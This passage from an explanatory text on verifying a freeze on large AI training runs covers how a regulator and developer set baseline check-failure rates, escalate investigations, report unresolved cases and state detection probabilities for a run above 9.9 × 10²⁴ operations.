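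The two sides should therefore measure the normal failure rate before the freeze, on machines doing known work. If one honest check in 10,000 fails and the regulator makes 50,000 checks by the end of May, it should expect about five failures. Six would be unremarkable if they came from different machines on different days, but six from neighbouring servers on the night of 4 April would need an explanation.

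They also need to agree in advance on how an investigation will proceed. Cankaya calls for a procedure that reveals more information at each stage and reliably ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. For run R, the regulator could first repeat the failed check on different equipment. If the check failed again, the developer would have to produce the records from the surrounding hours, and after that let inspectors examine the chips and question the engineers on duty. Each stage should have a deadline, and the agreement should state what the regulator will conclude if the developer refuses or has lost the records.

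Some investigations will probably end without a clear answer, whatever the procedure. The regulator should then report the case as unresolved and state how many chip-hours were involved, so that others can judge whether a forbidden training run could have fit within them.

If the records pass, the regulator's finding should be equally specific. With 356 inspections and no unexplained snapshots, it could report that the inspections would have had about a 99 per cent chance of catching a run above 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations on the listed chips. This does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that the developer kept its promise, because that also depends on how likely the developer was to cheat and whether it had unlisted chips.
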